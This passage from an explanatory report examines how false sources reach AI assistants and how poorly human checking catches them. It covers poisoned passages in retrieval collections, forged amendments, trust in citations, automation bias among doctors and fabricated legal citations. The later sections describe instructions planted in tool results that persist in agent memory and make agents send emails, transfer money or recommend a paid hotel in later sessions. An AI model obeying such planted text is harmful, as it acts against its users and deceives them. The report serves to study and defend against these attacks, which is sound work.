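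TRIS makes an exception for legitimate updates, and Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on 10 questions about events after the model's training ended. The consistency filter abstained on all 10, and the system removed none of the 50 genuine passages. This is reassuring about new events, but the test didn't include cases with one correct passage among many outdated ones. A short amendment might well fall outside the largest cluster, and the similarity filter would then remove it before the model could read it.

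For this reason, a system that reports the disagreement is safer than one that deletes the minority source. An assistant that has read all eleven files can tell the employee that ten give 90 days and that an amendment dated last week gives 60. She can then ask the legal department whether the amendment is genuine.

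## What a person checking an answer can and cannot catch

When the employee asks the legal department about the amendment, she checks the assistant's answer against evidence from outside the company's collection. Many checks are quicker, such as judging only whether the answer sounds right, or opening the cited file to look for the same words. Neither of these would catch the altered notice period.

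### Three ways to check a notice period

The quickest check is to compare the answer with what the reader already knows. This would probably catch an answer of 900 days, but the employee has no reason to doubt an answer of 30 days unless she remembers the real figure.

She can also open the cited file. If the copy were sound and the assistant had misread 90 days as 60, she would see the mistake. But the altered copy matches the false answer, so reading it makes her more confident in that answer and gives her a clause to show others.

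The checker's remaining option is to compare the answer with independent evidence, such as the signed original or the supplier's copy. This takes longer, and she has to know that the other document exists.

| What the assistant did | Answer | Does it sound right? | Does the cited file agree? | Does the signed original agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a sound copy | 900 days | No | No | No |
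| Misread a sound copy | 60 days | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated the altered copy | 30 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignored the altered copy and guessed | 90 days | Yes | No | Yes |

Opening the cited file is still worth doing because it can reveal misreadings. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about contracts, misreads an accurate file six times and correctly repeats a false file four times. An employee who reads every cited file carefully will find six of the ten errors, leaving four false answers among the other 94. If a better model misreads only one file but still repeats the four false ones, the same work will find one of five errors. As models misread their sources less often, this check catches a smaller share of the errors.

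### Why tone is a poor guide

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tested whether doubtful answers sound doubtful, as readers may expect. It used LightRAG, a system that searches both chunks of text and an automatically built graph of the things those chunks mention. LightRAG answered 150 questions about official guidance on UK building regulations, such as how wide an escape stair must be. The thesis then repeated the questions after adding false passages aimed at about half of them.

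The false passages cut the share of strictly correct answers by 21.6 percentage points, from 89.6% to 68.0%. The share of answers in strongly assertive language fell by only 4.3 points, from about 63% to 59%, and that drop could be due to chance. Hedging words appeared about once per thousand words in both conditions. Of the 16 answers graded as plainly wrong, 12 were strongly assertive, but 16 answers are too few to show that wrong answers sound more confident than right ones.

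Asking the model how sure it was didn't help much either. In a separate run, it rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With the clean collection, it gave 95% of its answers the top rating, and 91% of those were correct. With false passages in the collection, it gave 75% the top rating, and only 62% of those were correct. On the targeted questions, 134 answers got the top rating, and 12% of those were correct. A reader who checked only the answers rated below 5 would have missed many of the errors.

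A mention of conflict between sources was a more useful sign. None of the correct answers included one with the clean collection, but 9.4% did after the false passages were added. A reader who sees such a mention has good reason to look further, though most answers won't contain one.

The thesis covers one system running one commercial model, and its author wrote the questions. Similar results are still plausible elsewhere, because the answers probably took their tone from the retrieved passages, whether those were true or not. The false passages imitated the official style of the regulations, and the system prompted the model to answer from what it had retrieved.

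### How well people compare an answer with its source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, measured how well people do the second check. They gave 162 US adults answers that a language model had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering the location of the study, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

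All the original answers were accurate, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong ones and used them for about 30% of the answers participants saw. For example, one article described a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland, and the wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, Canada. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

Each of three groups had 54 people. The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The third read a language model's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

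| Support | Time per item | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (arithmetic) | Correct answers rejected (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The times cover only items that people judged correctly. The last two columns do not come from the paper but follow from its averages. Let c be the share of wrong answers that people caught and r the share of correct answers that they accepted. With 30% of answers wrong,

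accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the full article, this gives (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.74. The results are approximate because 30% was an average across participants. In the paper's own analysis of the wrong answers alone, people who read the explanation also did significantly worse than those with the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) and those with the passages (by 1.78).

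Most of this does not show up in overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the groups. This is because 70% of the answers were correct, so someone who accepted everything would score 70%. The group with explanations came fairly close to accepting everything. Out of every 100 answers, they would have accepted about 18 wrong ones, compared with about 8 for the group with the full article and 6 for the group with the passages. They trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, and were just as confident in their own judgments.

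The passages look like the best compromise, since they saved time without letting more errors through. However, they also led people to reject more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. Irons and colleagues link the difference between passages and explanations to older research on automation, which found that tools that fetch information tend to help people, while tools that also recommend a decision make them less likely to notice errors.

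The study's design may have made explanations look worse than they need to be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. A model told to judge neutrally might have misled fewer people, so 41% is not a general rate for AI explanations. The researchers suggest trying explanations that argue both for and against an answer, which have reduced but not eliminated such over-reliance in other studies.

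Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple answers (the location and the technology), accuracy was similar in all three groups. For answers that people had to check against several parts of the article (the threats, the main finding and the recommendations), accuracy was lower overall, and people with the full article did significantly better than those with the explanation. They also did better than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers made this comparison after their main analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a summary is harder for the manager to check than a single notice period is for the employee.

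All three articles were accurate, and every wrong answer contradicted its article. The study's catch rates therefore measure how well people detect unfaithful answers, not how well they detect false sources. If someone had changed Scotland to Alberta in the article itself, a careful participant would have marked Alberta as correct.

When someone has altered a source, the full document may still have one advantage over retrieved passages, because it includes any part the forger missed, such as an appendix that still gives the notice period as 90 days. A search for paragraphs resembling "30 days' notice to terminate" would find the altered clause first and might miss the appendix.

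### When software does the comparison

He's thesis also tested an automatic version of this check. A small language model compared each sentence of an answer with the cited text and judged whether the sentence followed from it, much as in faithfulness scoring.

When false passages were present and nothing filtered them out, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The verifier's confidence in those answers averaged 0.74, compared with 0.64 for correct ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer that had both passed, the correct one would have had the higher confidence only 21% of the time. Among answers that cited no planted text, the figure was 81%.

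The verifier worked as intended, since the planted passages did support the wrong answers. Showing users its confidence scores would therefore be misleading. A person who saw a high score beside the 30-day answer would probably feel even less need to look for the signed contract.

Used alone, the check also cut accuracy from 90% to 15% on questions that nobody had targeted, because it withheld most answers when it couldn't confirm every sentence. LightRAG cites whole files, so the verifier had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. A system with more precise citations would probably withhold fewer answers.

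### How often people open the source

Irons and colleagues excluded articles where people had not looked at the supporting material, so their results apply only to people who look at it. Few people seem to do so in everyday use.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no AI Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

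The 1% is probably a little low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links. They also collected the search pages in April, after the browsing, so some people may have seen a different page. An ordinary search result can also be a better check than a cited one if its information comes from a different source. The study can't show whether the AI Overviews caused people to click less, although the difference remained after the researchers accounted for query type and individual habits.

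People check citations more often in experiments than in everyday use, perhaps because they know someone is studying them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and about 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. Holding the mouse over the citation number, which revealed the web address, counted as checking. A reader can sometimes spot an irrelevant site from its address, but can't tell whether the page supports the answer.

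Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students mostly did so without opening any references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems, and some may have already known the answer to a question such as why leaves change colour.

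A rough calculation shows how much this matters even when the sources are sound:

share of misreadings caught = (share of answers whose source the reader opens) × (share of misreadings caught after opening it)

If readers open the source for one answer in ten and then do as well as the full-article group in the CSIRO study, they catch 0.10 × 0.74, or about 7%, of misreadings. If they open it for only 1% of answers, the rate from the Pew data, they catch less than 1%. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different people doing different tasks. It also leaves out errors that people notice without opening the source. When the source itself is false, readers who open it almost never catch the error, so opening it more often makes almost no difference.

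### Whether citations earn trust

Citations can make people trust an answer even if they never open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI search answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, with or without reference links. Some links were valid, and others were broken or invented. Adding links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, whether or not the links were valid.

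In a chatbot experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without any, even when the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. One citation raised trust as much as five. But people trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, and when they checked the citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

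The two studies may differ because they used different kinds of bad link. A random link can lead to a site whose address shows that it covers an unrelated subject. An invented link can look right until someone clicks on it. A link to the altered contract is even harder to recognize as bad, because it works, names the right contract and leads to a clause that matches the answer.

The studies also differ on who checks. In the chatbot experiment, people who checked citations tended to trust the answers less, either because they already had doubts or because checking raised them. In the larger experiment, people who trusted AI search more clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so a click is not good evidence that someone is being careful.

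*Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from AI search tools. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, and this preference was associated with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant association with preference. A language model classified the citations, and the results are correlations, so longer or better answers may explain some of the preference. *SciArena* (2025), which used a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, reports a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations, so at least some users pay attention to what a citation supports.

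These experiments used links that were broken, invented, random or irrelevant, which a reader can discover by opening them. None tested an accurate citation to a false document. A reader who opened one would find that the document supports the answer, so checking would presumably raise trust instead of lowering it.

Warnings are a possible alternative to citations. Li and Aral also tried colouring parts of an answer to show how confident the AI was, but this reduced trust whether the colours indicated high or low confidence. If people react to the marking itself, it won't help them tell false statements from true ones, especially when a model's confidence is as unreliable as it was in the building-regulations test.

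### When a false source explains away the truth

A false amendment can make a wrong answer harder to catch, even for a person who knows the correct one. In another part of He's thesis, the collection contained invented notices from a "2026 Amendment Booklet". One raised the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 mm to 900 mm, and another lowered the height of the guarding at roof edges from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm.

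There were three such notices, and the system answered a question about each one six times. All 18 answers repeated the invented value and said that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original. A typical answer gave the stair width as 800 mm in the 2019 edition and then said it was now 900 mm. Many of these answers counted as correct under the scoring rules because they included the true value, even though anyone following the advice would have used the false one.

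An architect who remembers 800 mm would notice the difference, but the answer gives her good reason to think her memory is out of date, and the cited booklet confirms the change. To catch the error, she has to look for the amendment in the government's own publications rather than in the collection's copy. The same applies to a forged memo that shortens the notice period in the supplier contract.

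Genuine amendments can cause similar mistakes. With a larger collection of official documents and no false ones, the system presented a new rule for tall blocks of flats as current before it had come into force. It cited the right booklet and gave a genuine value, but left out the rule's starting date. A reader who compares the number with the official text can therefore miss the mistake unless they also check when that text applies.

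The thesis recommends that answers name the document, edition and starting date they rely on, and that a competent person check values that affect safety against the governing document. This advice is sound, but the thesis tested only the system, not the people who would follow the advice. None of the user studies measured how often people look for independent evidence or how many false sources they catch when they do.

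People can do some of this checking before anyone asks a question, by deciding which files are genuine. The most effective defence in the thesis limited the search to text from files on an approved list. It raised accuracy on the targeted questions from 42% to 86% without judging whether any passage was true. The protection was incomplete because LightRAG had already copied some of the false claims into the descriptions in its graph, which the filter didn't cover. An approved list also depends on the person who approves the files. If the company had approved the altered contract, the assistant would still answer 30 days, and the employee couldn't tell from the answer that a signed original exists.

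## How far human checking limits harm in different tasks

A check prevents harm only if someone carries it out on a wrong answer, and only if it catches the error. Together with the chance that the error arises and the loss it causes, this gives a rough formula:

expected harm per question = (chance that the model reads a false text) × (chance that it adopts it) × (1 − share of outputs people check × share of errors a check catches) × (loss if someone acts on the error)

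In a hypothetical example, a model reads a false text for 40% of questions and adopts it 75% of the time, so 30% of its outputs are wrong. Human checkers catch and correct 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. Checking one output in ten leaves 27.6% of outputs wrong (0.30 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.80)), while checking all of them leaves 6% wrong. If each remaining error costs $1,000, the expected loss over 100 questions is $27,600 in the first case and $6,000 in the second.

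When people check only one output in ten, a better check hardly helps. If 30% of outputs are wrong, even a perfect check would leave 27% wrong. When people check every output, the share of errors they catch determines how many remain. An employee who compares the 30-day answer with the altered contract would catch almost no errors, so 30% of outputs would stay wrong however many answers like this she checked.

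The formula leaves out the cost of checking and the correct answers that people wrongly reject. Here, checking one output prevents an average loss of 0.30 × 0.80 × $1,000 = $240, so a check that costs more than that isn't worth making.

### When the chances depend on one another

Multiplying the average adoption rate by the average miss rate gives the right share of uncaught errors only if the two rates are independent, and often they aren't. Models adopt plausible false statements more often than absurd ones, and people presumably catch the plausible ones less often. Suppose half the false texts are plausible, half are absurd, and people check every output. The model adopts 70% of the plausible texts, and checkers catch 20% of the resulting errors. It adopts 10% of the absurd texts, and checkers catch all of the resulting errors. The average adoption rate and the average miss rate are both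 40%, so multiplying them suggests that 16% of false texts will cause an uncaught error. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 28%.

Checking is more useful when people check wrong answers more often than right ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants did this only when they saw certain cues about the model's uncertainty. With a cue about the whole answer, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. With cues about the relations stated within an answer, the figures were 34% and 16%. Without cues, there was no significant difference. Such cues would probably help less with the altered contract, because a model given one clear clause is unlikely to be uncertain.

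Users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. They may therefore check least often for the errors that most need outside evidence. But people may take more care over expensive decisions, which would make the formula too pessimistic.

Answers drawn from a shared file also share its errors, so one employee's check can help everyone who asks later. Suppose 50 employees ask about the notice period, and each independently has a 10% chance of checking the signed original and an 80% chance of spotting the error if she does. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. If she reports it and someone corrects the file, later users get the right answer.

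### Reports with too many claims to check

A long report may contain dozens of claims, and its reader may have time to check five. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what she learns if all five turn out to be true. For a report with n claims, of which f are false, the chance that b randomly chosen claims are all true is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If p is the share of reports that were sound to begin with, the chance that a report is sound after passing the check is

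p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The table assumes that half of all reports are sound, that the others contain two false claims each, and that the reader checks five claims.

| Claims in the report | Chance that a bad report passes | Chance that a report that passes is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 64% |
| 40 | 76% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

If a report has two errors, adding true claims makes it more likely to pass a check, and passing becomes weaker evidence that the report is good. To be at least 80% sure that a report that passes is good, the reader has to check 5 claims in a report of 10, or 40 in a report of 80. To be 90% sure, she has to check 7 in the shorter report or 53 in the longer one. The effect is much weaker if the number of errors grows with the length of the report.

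Whether passing a check is enough to justify relying on a report depends on the stakes. If relying on a sound report gains V and relying on a bad one loses L, relying on a report makes sense only when its chance of being sound is at least L / (V + L). When the loss is four times the gain, that threshold is 80%. Checking five claims and finding no errors would then justify relying on the report with 10 claims but not on the one with 20.

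Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern by simulating checks on sets of labelled claims. Every simulated check gave the right verdict, so the simulations test the arithmetic but not how accurately people check. When a report copies errors from a false document, comparing its claims with that document cannot reveal them, so q equals 1. The chance that the report is sound then stays at p, even after fifty such checks.

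Checking lines at random is also a poor strategy for a reader who knows what she needs. The manager would do better to compare the notice period and the prices with the signed contract.

### What makes a false article hard to verify

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how the effort needed to check false news articles varies. They made 5,880 requests to seven language models, using seven prompting methods and 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. Half the requests were for an invented article and half were for a misleading version of a real one. The models refused some of the requests.

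An AI judge scored each article from 1 to 5 on five features:

- how many checkable claims it made
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how credible its sources looked
- how closely it resembled real journalism
- how much work a check would take

The judge didn't look anything up, so its scores reflect how an article appears to an editor deciding what to check first. They don't measure how long people took or how many errors they found. On a sample of 100 articles, the judge agreed reasonably well with two human annotators, although both co-wrote the paper.

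Rewritten articles had more credible-looking sources than invented ones under six of the seven prompting methods, because they kept many of the real article's institutions and attributions. Invented articles usually looked harder to verify. A separate fact-checking agent with web search found support for 52% to 83% of the claims in rewritten articles under six of the methods. Like the altered contract, such an article is mostly true, and the surest way to find the change is to compare it with the original.

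Articles whose sources looked more credible tended to name people and organisations that existed, but how credible the sources looked was largely unrelated to whether the article's claims had support. Invented articles often combined a real institution, such as the US Federal Reserve, with an expert who doesn't exist. An editor who confirmed only that the institution was real would learn very little about the claim.

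On average, an article cost about 1.5 US cents to write and 18 cents for the agent to check. Checking cost from 3.6 times as much as writing for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 times as much for those by Grok 4.1 Fast. That range mostly reflects the models' prices, because checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. The agent couldn't settle claims that needed an expert or non-public records. Huang and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the search results.

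### Seven tasks compared

No published experiment appears to have given people the same corrupted source in several tasks and measured the harm that remained after they checked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier studies of how people respond to AI errors. The closest of these covered three domains and measured how often people detected errors and relied on the AI appropriately, but it tested the AI's own mistakes, not false sources. The table below is therefore an inference from what each task involves.

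| Task | Independent evidence | Cost of a check | Does an error show in use? | Can people undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stable fact | Usually plenty | Seconds or minutes | Often not | Usually |
| Summarising one document | Sometimes, outside the document | Moderate, if the reader knows what to check | Rarely before someone acts on a detail | Depends on the action |
| Writing a multi-source report | Often, but the sources may share an origin | High, and grows with length | Rarely | Easily before publication |
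| Extracting data | The original records, if they still exist | Low per item, high in total | Sometimes, as an odd total | Usually, if each value has a recorded source |
| Clinical advice | Examination, tests, guidelines, colleagues | Varies, often under time pressure | Sometimes, after harm to the patient | Often not |
| Legal citation | Official court records | Minutes per case | Often, when a judge or opponent looks it up | Partly |
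| Code or calculation | Tests or a second method | Low for sums, higher for programs | Often for crashes, rarely for a wrong input | Usually before release |

Errors about a stable fact, such as the first animal to orbit the Earth, are probably the easiest for people to catch, because many sources record the fact. Errors about a private document, such as the supplier contract, are much harder to catch, whether the model is summarizing the document or extracting data from it.

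People checking extracted data know which value to look for, while the reader of a summary has to choose which statements to doubt. In the CSIRO study by Irons and colleagues, for example, people judged one extracted answer at a time. But extraction often involves far more items to check. Comparing 5,000 notice periods with the signed originals would take about 167 hours at two minutes each. A random sample would show whether errors were common, but would probably miss a single altered contract.

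A crash often reveals faulty code, but a false input doesn't cause a crash. A program that calculates the last day to give notice would return 1 December from a false 30-day notice period without any warning, and a second program using the same period would return the same date. A test would catch the error only if its author had based the expected date on the signed contract.

### Doctors and wrong advice

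With clinical advice, the existence of evidence isn't enough to limit harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

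Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The score covers all six cases, including three with sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those three, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger still.

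Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had the image in front of them, so they didn't have to look for independent evidence. The system was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, so these figures don't give a rate for ordinary practice.

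A warning about a specific case may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw a note about ChatGPT's general accuracy, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

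All three experiments tested wrong advice, not false sources. If someone entered a false test result in a patient's record, all three rating models might read it and approve the advice based on it.

The evidence about false medical sources concerns models more than doctors. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in The Lancet Digital Health in which researchers added one invented recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that such notes misled the 20 models tested more often than mistakes in social media conversations did. A doctor would need medical knowledge to catch the false advice, and the study didn't test how often doctors catch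 it.

In another case, the false source reached the scientific literature. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers without peer review) about it in early 2024. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that chatbots didn't suggest the condition at first, but did after they had ruled out more common causes and been told about long hours at a screen. Three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal later retracted their paper.

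Reading the preprints would have exposed the fake, because they stated that the entire paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab. The Cureus paper's authors and reviewers apparently missed these clues or never looked, and a more careful forger wouldn't leave them. Osmanovic Thunström says the Cureus paper made the condition look more real to the chatbots before it was retracted.

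### Lawyers and cases that do not exist

In most of the documented legal failures, a model invented a court case and a lawyer cited it. A search of official court records reveals the error because the case isn't there.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025, with about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reported that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026. Law360 Canada (2026) found 111 Canadian decisions up to March 2026 that flagged 211 non-existent cases. These counts don't give an error rate, because they include only what courts caught and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

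National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which a defence lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. A few minutes in a legal database would probably have revealed the problem. By the same formula that applies to long reports, looking up five of the citations at random would have had a 75% chance of exposing at least one invented case, and looking up ten would have had a 95% chance. After more false citations in later filings, the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client.

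Lawyers don't always have time to check citations. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports on a Delaware brief that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

Looking up a case to confirm that it exists is also only a partial check. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the database also covers real cases that were misquoted, misrepresented, or cited after being overturned. Its entry for a British immigration case from November 2025 lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. A search for the case names would have revealed the fabricated authority, but someone would have had to read the other four to find the misrepresentations.

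None of these categories covers an accurate citation to a false document, so the database provides little evidence of how often lawyers rely on altered contracts or forged exhibits. There is also no official register in which to look up a forged exhibit.

A fabricated citation could later become a false source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent hallucinated authorities. If a database listed an invented case without a clear warning, a search system could retrieve the listing as evidence, and a lawyer checking the case would find an entry for it.

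## False entries in long-term memory

The assistant's saved note about the supplier contract can remain wrong after the legal department corrects the altered copy. If the employee asks in a new session when to write to the supplier, the assistant may rely on the note without searching and tell her that 1 December is early enough.

### How a text becomes a note

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes into long-term memory:

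- Something in the session tells the agent to save a statement.
- A standing instruction from the developer tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
- The system condenses a conversation that has grown too long, and keeps the result.
- The agent writes up a finished task as a procedure to reuse.

In the last three, the model selects what to keep. A useful assistant should remember a notice period, so the false figure can be saved without special wording. Dash and colleagues argue that a model condensing a conversation treats repetition as a sign of importance, so a figure that appears in the contract copy, an email and a summary is more likely to be kept.

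When an agent saves information to long-term memory, the source is often lost, as it is in summaries, and the note may then look like something the user said. In one example, a web page claims that the user prefers to skip the second step of a login, and the agent stores this as her preference. In later sessions, nothing distinguishes it from preferences she expressed herself.

A stored note still has to reach the model again. Some systems search their notes for each task, and others load them all when a session starts. The chance that a false note affects a later session is therefore

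(chance that the system stores it) × (chance that the session reads it, once stored) × (chance that the model relies on it, once read)

### One text and many later tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured these stages for five memory systems. They built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat tool Slack, each 3 to 60 sessions long. In every session, the memory system supplied notes, the agent did the task, and the system updated its memory. The researchers planted one instruction in one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again, so in later sessions the instruction could only come from memory.

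The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Instruction stored | Later tasks that read it | Later tasks that followed it | Sequences affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
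| Letta | A core that is always in the prompt, plus searchable archives | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | A graph of things and their relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the instruction, so most of the differences arose later. In one banking run, Graphiti had saved the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which left out the instruction. Memora, by contrast, could follow a link from a harmless fact to the session that contained the planted text. With Letta, the instruction affected few sequences but a similar share of tasks, which suggests that once it entered the permanent core, it influenced most of the tasks that followed.

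Texts tailored to each memory system did more damage, raising the share of later tasks that followed the instruction by 2 to 31 percentage points, to 44% for A-MEM and 46% for Letta. With A-MEM, the agent followed the instruction in only 19% of the sessions where it first read the text. Some of the gap between first reading and later tasks arises because the researchers chose these texts for their later effect. But they also suggest that several notes repeating an instruction can make it look like an established requirement, and the same would apply to a mistaken figure.

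In sequences that mixed the four kinds of work, tailored instructions influenced fewer tasks as more sessions passed, except with Letta, where they kept influencing about 15% of tasks even after more than 30 sessions. In another test, the memory already held about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. Letta then followed the instruction in none of the later tasks, and the other systems followed it in 2% to 5% of them. Even so, Memora followed it at least once in 45% of these sequences.

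All these figures concern instructions, such as to send an email or transfer $10. They show how long planted text can last in memory and how often it comes back, but not how often a model would believe a false notice period.

### Recommendations planted for profit

The travel tasks in MemoryDojo are a partial exception, because their planted text is meant to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a February 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which describes a real counterpart and calls it "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

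A planted recommendation can be worded as a factual claim, which may be false ("This is the best hotel in town"), or as an instruction ("recommend this hotel"). The user gets the same advice either way. She is less likely to recognise it as advertising than she would be on a web page, because the assistant may present it as a suggestion based on her own preferences.

A company that gets a recommendation into an assistant's memory needs the assistant to read its text only once, whereas Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs had to appear in the search results each time someone asked. But the stored recommendation reaches only that assistant's user, so the company would need many users' assistants to read its text to affect many people. The sandbox experiments in MemoryDojo can't show how often companies succeed.

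### Harmful alone, together or later

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, divide false memories into three levels by when the harm becomes visible.

At the first level, one record is harmful by itself, like the note that gives 30 days.

Some records are harmful only in combination. One note might say that the company moved some suppliers to new terms in June, another that the new terms allow 30 days' notice, and a third that the paper supplier was among those moved. Each looks like ordinary office news, so someone checking them one at a time would have little reason to object.

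A third-level record has no effect until a particular event occurs. In one of the paper's examples, the record is an instruction to copy an outside address into the monthly financial report, so it affects the agent only when the agent prepares that report.

The researchers tested 1,227 cases with ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three ways of storing memory. The models gave the correct response 94% of the time without the false records. When the false records were present, the models gave the attacker's response in 45% of cases at the first level, 52% at the second and 77% at the third.

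The second level would be more dangerous if the fragments were easier to retrieve together. The system passed only three records to the model, so a fragment was often missing. In tests with defences that screen new notes, the fragments measurably affected the model's answer in 84% of the second-level cases where all of them reached it.

The storage format mattered less than the level. The false response appeared in 68% of cases when the system kept whole passages, 63% when it kept passages along with summaries, and 57% when it split passages into separate facts. Gao and colleagues suggest that splitting weakens a false update because the search may return only part of it.

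These rates are much higher than those in MemoryDojo, mainly because MemPoison asks a question chosen to bring up the false record, while MemoryDojo counts every later task, including many to which the instruction was irrelevant. MemPoison's rate fell as memory filled up. With 500 other records in memory, it was between 39% and 44% in the main tests on two existing memory systems, and about 21% when one of them used a different search method.

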